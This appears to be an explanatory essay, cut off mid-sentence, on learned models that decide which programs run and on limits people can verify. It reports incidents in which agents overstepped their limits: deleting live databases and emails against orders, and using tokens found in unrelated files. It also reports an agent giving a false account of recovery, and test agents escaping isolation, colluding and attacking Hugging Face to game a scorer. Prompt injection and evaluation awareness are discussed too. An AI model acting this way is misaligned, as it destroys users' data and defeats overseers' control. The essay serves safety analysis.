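# Learned models that decide which programs run: the risks, and the case for limits people can verify

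## What does it mean for a learned model to decide which programs run?

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs decide which programs run on a computer, with what arguments or in what order. Software has started and stopped other software since the first operating systems, but programmers previously wrote the conditions for doing so. In a learned controller, those conditions are contained in the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusted.

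Engineers have built two main kinds of learned controller. The first kind, an agent, is built on a language model and works in a loop, proposing an action, receiving the result and then proposing the next action. An action is one thing the controller causes other software to do, such as running a shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system to start a program) or calling a service over a network. The second kind is a learned policy inside an operating system or data centre. It makes smaller decisions far more often, such as which waiting task gets the processor next or how many machines a job may occupy.

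### A fixed rule and an open request

On many Linux computers, systemd, the software that starts and manages background services, also removes the temporary files that programs leave behind. According to systemd's *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely*, it removes files by default once nothing has read or changed them for 10 days in /tmp/ or 30 days in /var/tmp/. The rule has definite exceptions for files that a program has locked, files that carry a particular permission flag, and files whose names match a pattern the administrator has excluded.

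Under this rule, a program that runs for weeks can lose a file it still needs, and files unpacked from an old archive can carry dates that make them eligible for deletion immediately. But both failures follow from the text of the rule, so anyone who reads it can work out beforehand which files will be deleted. systemd's documentation lists several ways for a programmer to protect the ones that should stay.

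Now suppose a user types "free up disk space" to an agent instead. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, handles such a request. An ordinary program called the harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's sentence. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. Here the model might request the shell tool with the command `du`, which reports how much space each folder takes. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

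Say the output shows 40 gigabytes of disk images in a folder called `old-vm`, 12 gigabytes in a cache that the next software build would recreate, and 6 gigabytes in `backup-2024`. The model then proposes a deletion. The harness runs that too and appends the result, and this repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same loop for the company's coding agent, as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information.

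Nobody stated in any of these steps what may be deleted. The user's sentence gives a goal but names no files. The shell tool's definition has one required field, the command, and accepts any command. The harness runs whatever it receives unless somebody has configured it otherwise. The general instructions may advise caution, but that advice is one more input to the model. The model therefore chooses between the build cache and the backup when it makes the second proposal, using an internal criterion that nobody can look up.

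The model may well choose better than the 30-day rule would, because it can take account of what a folder is for, which a rule about dates cannot. That is why people use agents for such jobs. But a user who wants to know in advance which files will be removed has no rule to read. The model may also make many such choices, since an agent could, as Bolin notes, make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message.

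### Learned policies that share out processors and memory

Users usually don't see the other kind of learned controller at work. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, a scheduler for Spark, a system that spreads data-processing jobs over many machines. Each job has stages, some of which must wait for others to finish. Whenever a job arrives or a stage ends, Decima's neural network takes in the state of the cluster and outputs which stage should run next and how many workers its job may have. On a cluster of 25 machines, Decima improved average job completion time by at least 21 percent over hand-tuned methods, and by up to a factor of two under heavy load.

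The researchers gave Decima a goal, such as a low average completion time, but no scheduling rules, so it learned its own. In a demonstration with ten database queries, it gave them unequal shares of the machines, which nobody had asked for, and finished five within the first 40 seconds. This improved the average completion time by 19 percent compared with a scheduler that divides the machines fairly.

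Android phones are a more familiar case, where a fixed rule or a learned model can do the same job. The system groups apps by how likely the user is to open them, and it strictly limits background jobs, alarms and internet access for apps in the "rare" group. Android Developers' *Power management* explains that a preinstalled app may use machine learning to assign the groups, and that phones without such an app go by how recently the user opened each app. A user can work out an app's group from that fallback rule, but *Power management* warns that the learned model can put a recently used app in the "rare" group because it predicts that nobody will need the app for several hours.

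These policies can do less than agents. Decima picks from the stages that are ready to run, so its worst decisions delay work or waste machine time. An agent with a shell can write any command the computer can execute, including ones that destroy data.

The two kinds also overlap when a learned model writes the scheduler's code. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) presents a framework in which language-model agents study a workload and then write a Linux scheduling policy for it. *Polymorph* (2026) describes a Linux scheduler that a coding agent wrote once, as ordinary code. Every two seconds it reads a few counters, and if the processors are at least 99 percent busy and each waking task brings at least 400 microseconds of work, it switches to a setting for heavy computation. A learned model wrote that condition, but a person can read it, and it stays the same until someone edits it. By the definition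 above, the finished scheduler is not a learned controller, because no model's output decides anything while it runs.

### What training optimises

Decima learned by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. The network schedules a simulated workload, receives a numerical reward after each decision, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that decisions which led to high reward become more likely. *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025) applies the method to a scheduler inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with rewards for losing fewer records of system activity and for leaving processors idle less. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\tau$ for one run of the system and $R(\tau)$ for the total reward in that run, training looks for

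$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \theta}\,[R(\tau)],$$

the parameters that give the highest reward on average over the runs they produce.

Developers train an agent's language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, then adjust it with examples of good behaviour and with rewards for answers that people prefer or tasks it completes. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of attempts to give such agents formal safety guarantees, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) write that the models generate plans through statistical pattern matching over their training data rather than through sound logical inference. Whether or not that description is right, every stage of training raises an average score.

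An average can improve while individual cases get much worse. For example, if a new schedule finishes nine jobs 10 seconds sooner and a tenth 80 seconds later, the average completion time falls by one second, and training to reduce that average favors the new schedule. Rare disasters can be outweighed in the same way. If, for illustration, an ordinary success earns a reward of 1 and a destructive deletion, which happens once in 10,000 training runs, brings a penalty of 100, the deletions lower the average reward by 0.01. A habit that causes them still raises the average if it also increases success on ordinary tasks by two percentage points. A developer can make the deletion less likely by raising the penalty or adding more examples of the dangerous case, but the trained model is still a set of parameters that makes some outputs probable and others improbable, with no explicit rule that allows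 deleting caches but forbids deleting backups.

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about operating systems in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*. They write that it may be hard to encode every bad state of a system in the score that training optimises, and that the trained policy is seldom optimal for every input anyway. An update to the kernel can also make the training data stale. They do not oppose learned policies, which have done significantly better on average than the standard ones at several tasks. After decades of work on hand-written policies, systems may still spend half a second allocating one large block of memory, or leave processors idle while tasks wait. When a hand-written policy misbehaves, though, an engineer can read the code to find out why.

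### A short history

Researchers were training neural networks to call programs before language models could. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, built a network that outputs, at each step, the next program to call, the arguments to pass to it, and the probability that the current program should end. When that probability exceeds 0.5, control returns to the program that called the current one. They trained the network on recorded examples of correct runs, making the recorded choices as probable as possible. One network learned 21 programs for tasks such as adding numbers digit by digit and sorting a list.

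In their design, the network could call only the programs stored in its memory, a limit that later systems lost. It chose a program by producing a string of numbers and finding the closest match in that memory. Only one of the stored programs could change the environment, and it did so through small actions such as moving a pointer or writing a digit. If the network called the wrong program at the wrong time, the harm was limited to a wrong sum.

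Learned schedulers followed in the data centre because, as the survey *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024) explains, hand-written scheduling heuristics are hard to devise and to retune when the workload changes. Decima was one of several systems that used reinforcement learning to avoid these problems.

Language models now also choose which programs to run. Dantas and colleagues class Toolformer and ReAct as foundational systems. The online primer *Claude Code* describes ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022, as interleaving written reasoning with the use of tools. The primer also notes that products have since moved from single exchanges towards long sessions in which the model plans, runs commands and adjusts to the results. Since 2015, the range of possible actions has grown from 21 small programs to nearly anything a user could type at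 a keyboard.

### From the model's output to its effect

A language model produces text, and text deletes nothing until other software acts on it. Everything that people can do to restrain an agent from outside happens between those two points. In outline, the path looks like this:

1. The model outputs a proposed action, for example the shell tool with a command that finds old disk images and deletes them.
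2. A gate receives the proposal. The gate is the component that allows, blocks or changes each action before it takes effect, and it decides by a rule set, the written conditions that someone has given it.
3. Where the rules call for a further decision, the gate can ask for confirmation, a pause in which a person must approve the action, or it can consult a judge, a learned model that decides whether another model's action may run.
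4. The operating system runs the approved command, possibly inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs a process can reach.
5. The files disappear, and the command's output goes back into the prompt for the next round.

Claude Code has a version of each of these parts. By default, according to Anthropic, the disk-space agent could run `du` without asking, because that command only reads, but a `find` command with the `-delete` option would prompt the user for approval. In automatic mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions such as shell commands before they run and allows or blocks each one it reviews. In one sandboxing mode, commands that can run inside the sandbox need no approval, and the rest go through the usual rules and prompts.

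According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the gate's rules act inside the agent's own program before a tool runs, while the sandbox acts at the level of the operating system, on shell commands and the processes they start. A control at one level doesn't automatically cover what happens at the other. In Codex, for example, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions. Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize the arrangement as two questions that a user should settle deliberately: what the agent can access, and when it must ask.

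A limit is a restriction that software outside the model enforces and that holds whatever the model outputs. A gate rule that blocks a command is a limit, and so is the boundary of a sandbox. A prompt instruction to leave backups alone is not a limit, even if the agent always obeys it. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its manual, which describes permission rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model" and adds that written instructions affect only what the model tries to do.

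### When people can verify a limit

A limit is human-verifiable if a person can read it, compare it with what was intended and test it, without relying on the model's account of what it did or why. The 30-day rule clearly qualifies, because an administrator can create a file, set its dates back 31 days, run the cleaner and check whether the file is gone. A sandbox that lets an agent write only inside one project folder also qualifies, because anyone can start a program in it and try to write somewhere else.

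People can read an instruction such as "delete nothing important", but it fails the test because only the model decides what counts as important. A judge model is separate from the model that acts and may catch many problems, but its standard is also in trained parameters, so people can sample its verdicts but can't read the condition behind them. Requiring confirmation passes only in part, because people can check the rule that makes the agent stop and ask, but the quality of the answer depends on the person who gives it.

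Saxena and colleagues propose one-line limits for schedulers, such as a rule that no task that is ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds. They also propose software that would watch for breaches inside the kernel. Checking that limit takes a clock and a record of waiting times, so no one has to understand why the network picked one task over another or predict which task it will pick next.

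People still have to choose the 100 milliseconds and decide which folder the agent may write to. If the agent may write to the project folder and the only copy of the backup is there, the agent can delete it even though the sandbox works as its owner verified.

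## What has gone wrong, and how large could the harm be?

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, before he knew whether the data could be recovered. Much of the press coverage repeats his account.

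### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes so that mistakes don't reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its keys were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

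To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes the caller to give a service commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's service also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent sent a single call, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept its backups in the same place, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

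On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" once he learned of the problem (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions of this kind.

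Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane wrote that it could not, because every Railway token gave full control. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, lists narrower kinds of token and states that this one had the broadest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's sign-up steps made the broad token the easiest to create. So the owner could have limited the damage beforehand, but only if he had known that he could choose a narrower token.

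They also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, while separate disaster copies remained at another site. Early reports relied on Crane's first post and described a lasting gap in the data, which Crane's later statement contradicts. Techzine, for example, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* described a partial backup with significant gaps.

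When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, objects that a language model will confess to anything if asked in the right way. The objection is a good one, because the model produced its explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and nobody can check it against what happened inside the model at the time. The rule that the agent quoted against itself forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking code versions. The agent deleted the volume through a web request, not a git command, so it broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording.

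The Daily WTF also puts part of the blame on PocketOS's settings. According to its documentation, Cursor asks for human approval before acting through outside tools unless the user has exempted the tool, and the site argues that teams like this one turn such protections off. But the command Crane published went directly from the shell to Railway without using Railway's tool for agents, so it isn't clear this setting would have mattered.

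### Agents that had orders to wait

Two months earlier, an agent had deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an assistant that acts on a person's email, calendar and files. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

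Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she believes its size triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the agent's program replaces earlier text with a shorter version. By her account, the shorter version left out her instruction. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she did not yet know whether she had missed one.

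She could not stop the agent from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it to stop while the deletions continue. She finally ran to the computer and shut down the processes there. Retellings have exaggerated the loss. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a speaker at a Barcelona conference who said the agent had deleted her entire inbox.

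Yue had asked for confirmation in a prompt, but no separate step enforced it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the same lesson and adds that a person may intervene too late once an agent has started. After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting, but that rule is also only an instruction to the model.

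In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts what the agent builds. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. He tried anyway and got the data back.

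In that case, believing the agent would have made a recoverable loss permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. Both are limits in the sense of the previous section, whereas the freeze had depended on the agent obeying it.

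### What 290 reports can show

Famous cases may be unusual, so a wider sample is useful. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. GitHub, where developers post bug reports, was the source of 205 reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

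The researchers read 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44 percent involved overwritten files, 39 percent deletions and 17 percent leaked secrets. In 42 percent, the harm reached beyond the project folder where the agent involved was supposed to be working.

The researchers looked for causes in the model that proposes a command, the harness that runs it, and the user who approves it.

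| Party | What went wrong | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instruction ignored or lost | 56 |
| | Attacker's instruction followed | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | Protection failed or did not apply | 147 |
| | Rules too rigid for the task | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Approved everything automatically | 80 |
| | Approval request did not show the effect | 31 |

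The numbers overlap because one accident can have several causes. In one report, an agent was supposed to delete a file named "~", but in the shell an unprotected tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. In another, a user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. In 38 of the 56 reports about instructions, the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of a long session, as Yue believes hers did. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix the problem of dropped instructions, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

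The harness has the highest count, partly because of how the researchers assign causes. They count a protection that failed to stop the damage as a cause, and most damage passes some protection that could have been stricter. They also built a file system meant to close the gaps they describe, so they had a reason to look closely at this layer. But the cases are public, and anyone can check them.

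The study cannot show how often agents cause damage. Nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble in those two years, and the people who wrote reports selected themselves. People are more likely to report a lost thesis than an overwritten file they restored in a minute. This could inflate the finding that 40 percent of losses with a known outcome were unrecoverable. Suppose agents make 1,000 damaging mistakes, of which 50 are unrecoverable. If users report half of those 50 but only 4 percent of the other 950, the public record will contain 25 permanent losses and 38 others. Permanent losses would then make up about 40 percent of the reports but only 5 percent of the mistakes.

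Unnoticed damage distorts the record in the other direction, because a user who never notices a missing file can't report it. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account in another 11 percent. The counts also don't show which products are riskier. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the difference may come from how many people use each one and where they post their complaints.

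### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, with examples from the company's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour.

The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent interprets the goal correctly but goes further than the user would approve of. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens to use. Another agent's deployment failed a safety check, so it tried again with an option that skips the check.

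The second is the honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or another person's branch of the code for its own. In a similar case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to somebody else.

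The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Of the 168 reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection in which the model was a cause, 21 (one in eight) involved prompt injection, and the other 147 happened without an attacker.

The last possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it.

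The PocketOS deletion fits the first two descriptions. Using a token found in an unrelated file is overeager by Anthropic's definition, and if the agent's explanation is true, it also mistook a live volume for a staging one. An observer without access to the model's reasons can't tell how much each contributed. But the volume would have been lost either way, and Anthropic concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. A rule against deleting live volumes, like the waiting-time limit for schedulers, doesn't depend on knowing the model's reasons.

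### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI is harder to fit into the four categories. In July 2026 the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but many found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

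Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend and later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

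The agents had restored their message channel by July 8, and the alarm that led OpenAI to the activity came on July 19. A team inside OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what those signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

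Most of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. The agents looked for ways to make it seem that they had solved them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

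In reasoning logs released in August, one agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and joined anyway. The logs make an earlier account harder to believe. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. Anthropic's term "honest mistake" does not describe what the agents did. Their conduct resembles overeager behaviour taken very far, except that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and took up goals that other agents had passed to them.

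The figures also allow a rough estimate of how common the behaviour was. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message channel were at most 6 percent, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5 percent. These agents were under pressure from a hacking test with impossible tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to an agent that tidies a disk. Anthropic's post describes 52 real overeager actions, which the company collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. That set is useful for testing a safeguard, but it doesn't provide an everyday rate either, because Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it searched.

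### What makes the harm larger

Even a very low rate can produce regular accidents when agents act quickly and often. If each action is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful action among $N$ independent ones is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful and a session contains 300 actions. A single user faces a risk of harm of about 0.3 percent per session, while a company that runs 10,000 such sessions a day should expect about 30 harmful actions daily. Speed also leaves less time to stop a harmful action. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS, and Yue, who was watching, still lost hundreds of messages before she reached her computer.

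A model's privileges determine how much harm a single action can do, as the comparison between Decima and an agent with a shell showed. Coding agents usually run with all the rights of the person who started them, so they can reach private documents and passwords as well as the project. PocketOS lost its whole database because a token meant for domain names allowed a request that would otherwise have failed.

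Copies of the same model can also fail together. Let $n$ copies each fail on a given day with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The expected number of failures is $np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, an average of 10 fail per day. If the copies fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and a day with 50 failures practically never happens. At a correlation of 0.5, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 70. Most days then have few failures or none, and on some days hundreds of copies fail at once. An organisation that has prepared for 10 failures a day would not be ready for those days.

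Human employees rarely make the same mistake in the same hour, but copies of a model have the same parameters, so an unusual input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how strong this effect can be. Of the 533 agents active on the message channel while the attack was growing, over 90 percent quickly joined. Shared parameters can't explain all of that, because the agents also read each other's messages and sometimes took orders from one another, but the harm to the people attacked is the same either way.

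How much of the harm lasts depends on whether someone can reverse the action. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had copies that the agent's call did not delete, but by then the rental firms had spent a Saturday without their bookings. Some actions can't be reversed. If a password leaks, its owner can replace it, but whoever copied it will still know what they read in the meantime.

The argument that learned controllers could cause a catastrophe combines these factors. For example, many hospitals might use agents built on one model to maintain their record systems, with rights to change live data. A software update could create a situation that the model misreads, and the copies would all respond in the same way within minutes. If the agents can reach the backups, those may be lost too. Each error could be as ordinary as the one at PocketOS, and the model need not be hostile. None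 of the accidents above combined all of these factors in a system on which lives depend. Whether a future accident could do so depends largely on operators' choices, such as how many of them rely on the same model, what rights they give it, and where they keep their backups.

### Ordinary access failures or early loss of control?

Many security professionals would blame bad administration for this incident. Mondaq's legal commentary on PocketOS lists four failures: a token with too many rights, no confirmation before deletion, backups beside the live data, and no human approval for irreversible steps. It argues that the agent did what an unsupervised contractor with the same access might have done, and that security staff have known the remedies for decades. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper, calling the deletion "an access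 control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy".

The PocketOS record supports much of this. The deletion command carried a valid token, although Mondaq describes it as unauthenticated. Railway's system confirmed that the caller had permission. Abdelwahab writes that a script with the same token would have received the same response. If the token had been valid only for domain names, the agent's mistaken plan would have ended in an error message.

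But the token had sat in that file without harming anyone. An ordinary program uses only the permissions its programmer had in mind, so a company can grant far too many and never find out. An agent that meets an obstacle will try other routes, and any spare permission may provide one. Abdelwahab adds that the link between what an agent is asked to do and what it does is looser than for a human user. So even if the PocketOS incident was an access failure, learned controllers make such failures more harmful.

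The other view is that these are early signs of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that this might be the last such warning "we get".

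There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, weakened their safeguards, and given them tasks that may have no solution. The agents were also badly organised. They got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause, and activity on the channel fell sharply as their runs ended. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the evaluation and quarantined the model. People had lost control of the agents for days mainly because they had not noticed what the agents were doing.

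Still, the access-management view explains this incident much less well than it explains PocketOS. Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face, and OpenAI had set up barriers meant to keep them off the internet. An administrator who listed every permission the agents had been given would not have found Hugging Face's servers among them. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the three earlier accidents, because those agents used access that somebody had left open to them. But if a controller can find and exploit flaws in the barriers themselves, the operator can no longer tell from its permissions the most it could do, and also has to ask whether the barriers will hold against that particular model.

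## Can we tell in advance what the model will run?

An operator who could predict a model's actions could rely less on barriers. Operators can try to predict what a model will do by running it many times and counting its failures, by examining its internal states and the reasoning it writes, or by proving mathematically that its outputs stay within certain bounds.

### How much a clean test record can rule out

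Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent test runs without a harmful action, and let $p$ be the true chance of harm in each run. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers rule out any value of $p$ that would have made the clean record less than 5 percent likely, so the largest value they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

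$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, after ten thousand runs without a failure we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03 percent. If users then start the agent a million times a day, a rate that high would mean 300 failures daily. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the operator would need about three million runs without a failure.

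A short record without failures does not rule out a high failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that gives an agent more freedom after ten approvals without a failure, and calculates that ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent. Reviewers were also watching those trials, but the operator wants to know how often the agent fails when nobody is watching.

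The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers run 100 tasks 100 times each, they have 10,000 runs. But if the agent does much the same thing each time it gets a given task, those runs provide little more evidence than 100 runs would, and the bound is closer to 3 percent than to 0.03 percent.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Only the first number is feasible under existing practice.

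A published failure rate of zero is often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits AI developers' reported results, points out that 0 percent doesn't even establish that there were no failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor a rounding convention. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares rates of destructive actions in realistic workplace tasks when models had no instructions about when to ask for approval. The rate was 0.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, and 2.9 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One failure in 3,000 runs would also round to 0.0 percent.

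The same document describes a larger test, based on 54,218 tasks from OpenAI staff's own use of Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra continue it while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the continuations (0.063 percent) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks. Astra was flagged less than half as often, but at a million tasks a day, its rate would still mean about 630 flags.

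### When the job differs from the test

The bound from the rule of three applies only if the same process generates the test runs and the later ones. But users phrase requests in new ways, administrators connect new tools, and updates change what commands do. A command that was harmless in every test can delete more than before if a new version of a program handles its options differently. The bound then no longer applies, and nobody can tell how far off it is without new tests.

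Small changes to a test, including ones a tester might not think to make, can greatly change how often a model misbehaves in it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked on extremely hard hacking problems and never attacked either of two planted services that were off limits. The UK AI Security Institute also gave it hard hacking problems, but in a simulation where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when its instructions left open whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled this out more explicitly.

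A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41 to 51 percent of its samples, depending on how much reasoning it allowed the model. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

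Some newer methods get more information from the same number of runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to what a much larger deployment would encounter. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen. On recorded agent sessions, the bound held throughout 3,000 sessions in 97.3 percent of trials.

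But both methods work only if future use resembles past use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for multi-step tasks, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions about how results carry over to new conditions, and that audits don't test those assumptions.

### Reading the model's internal states

Behaviour in tests is an imperfect guide, so researchers have also tried to look at the computation directly. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it holds a long list of numbers called an activation. Each layer updates the activation, and the model uses the final version to choose the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a method, called the Jacobian lens, for translating activations in the middle layers into words.

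They calculate how a slight change to an activation in a middle layer would alter the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix for each layer $\ell$,

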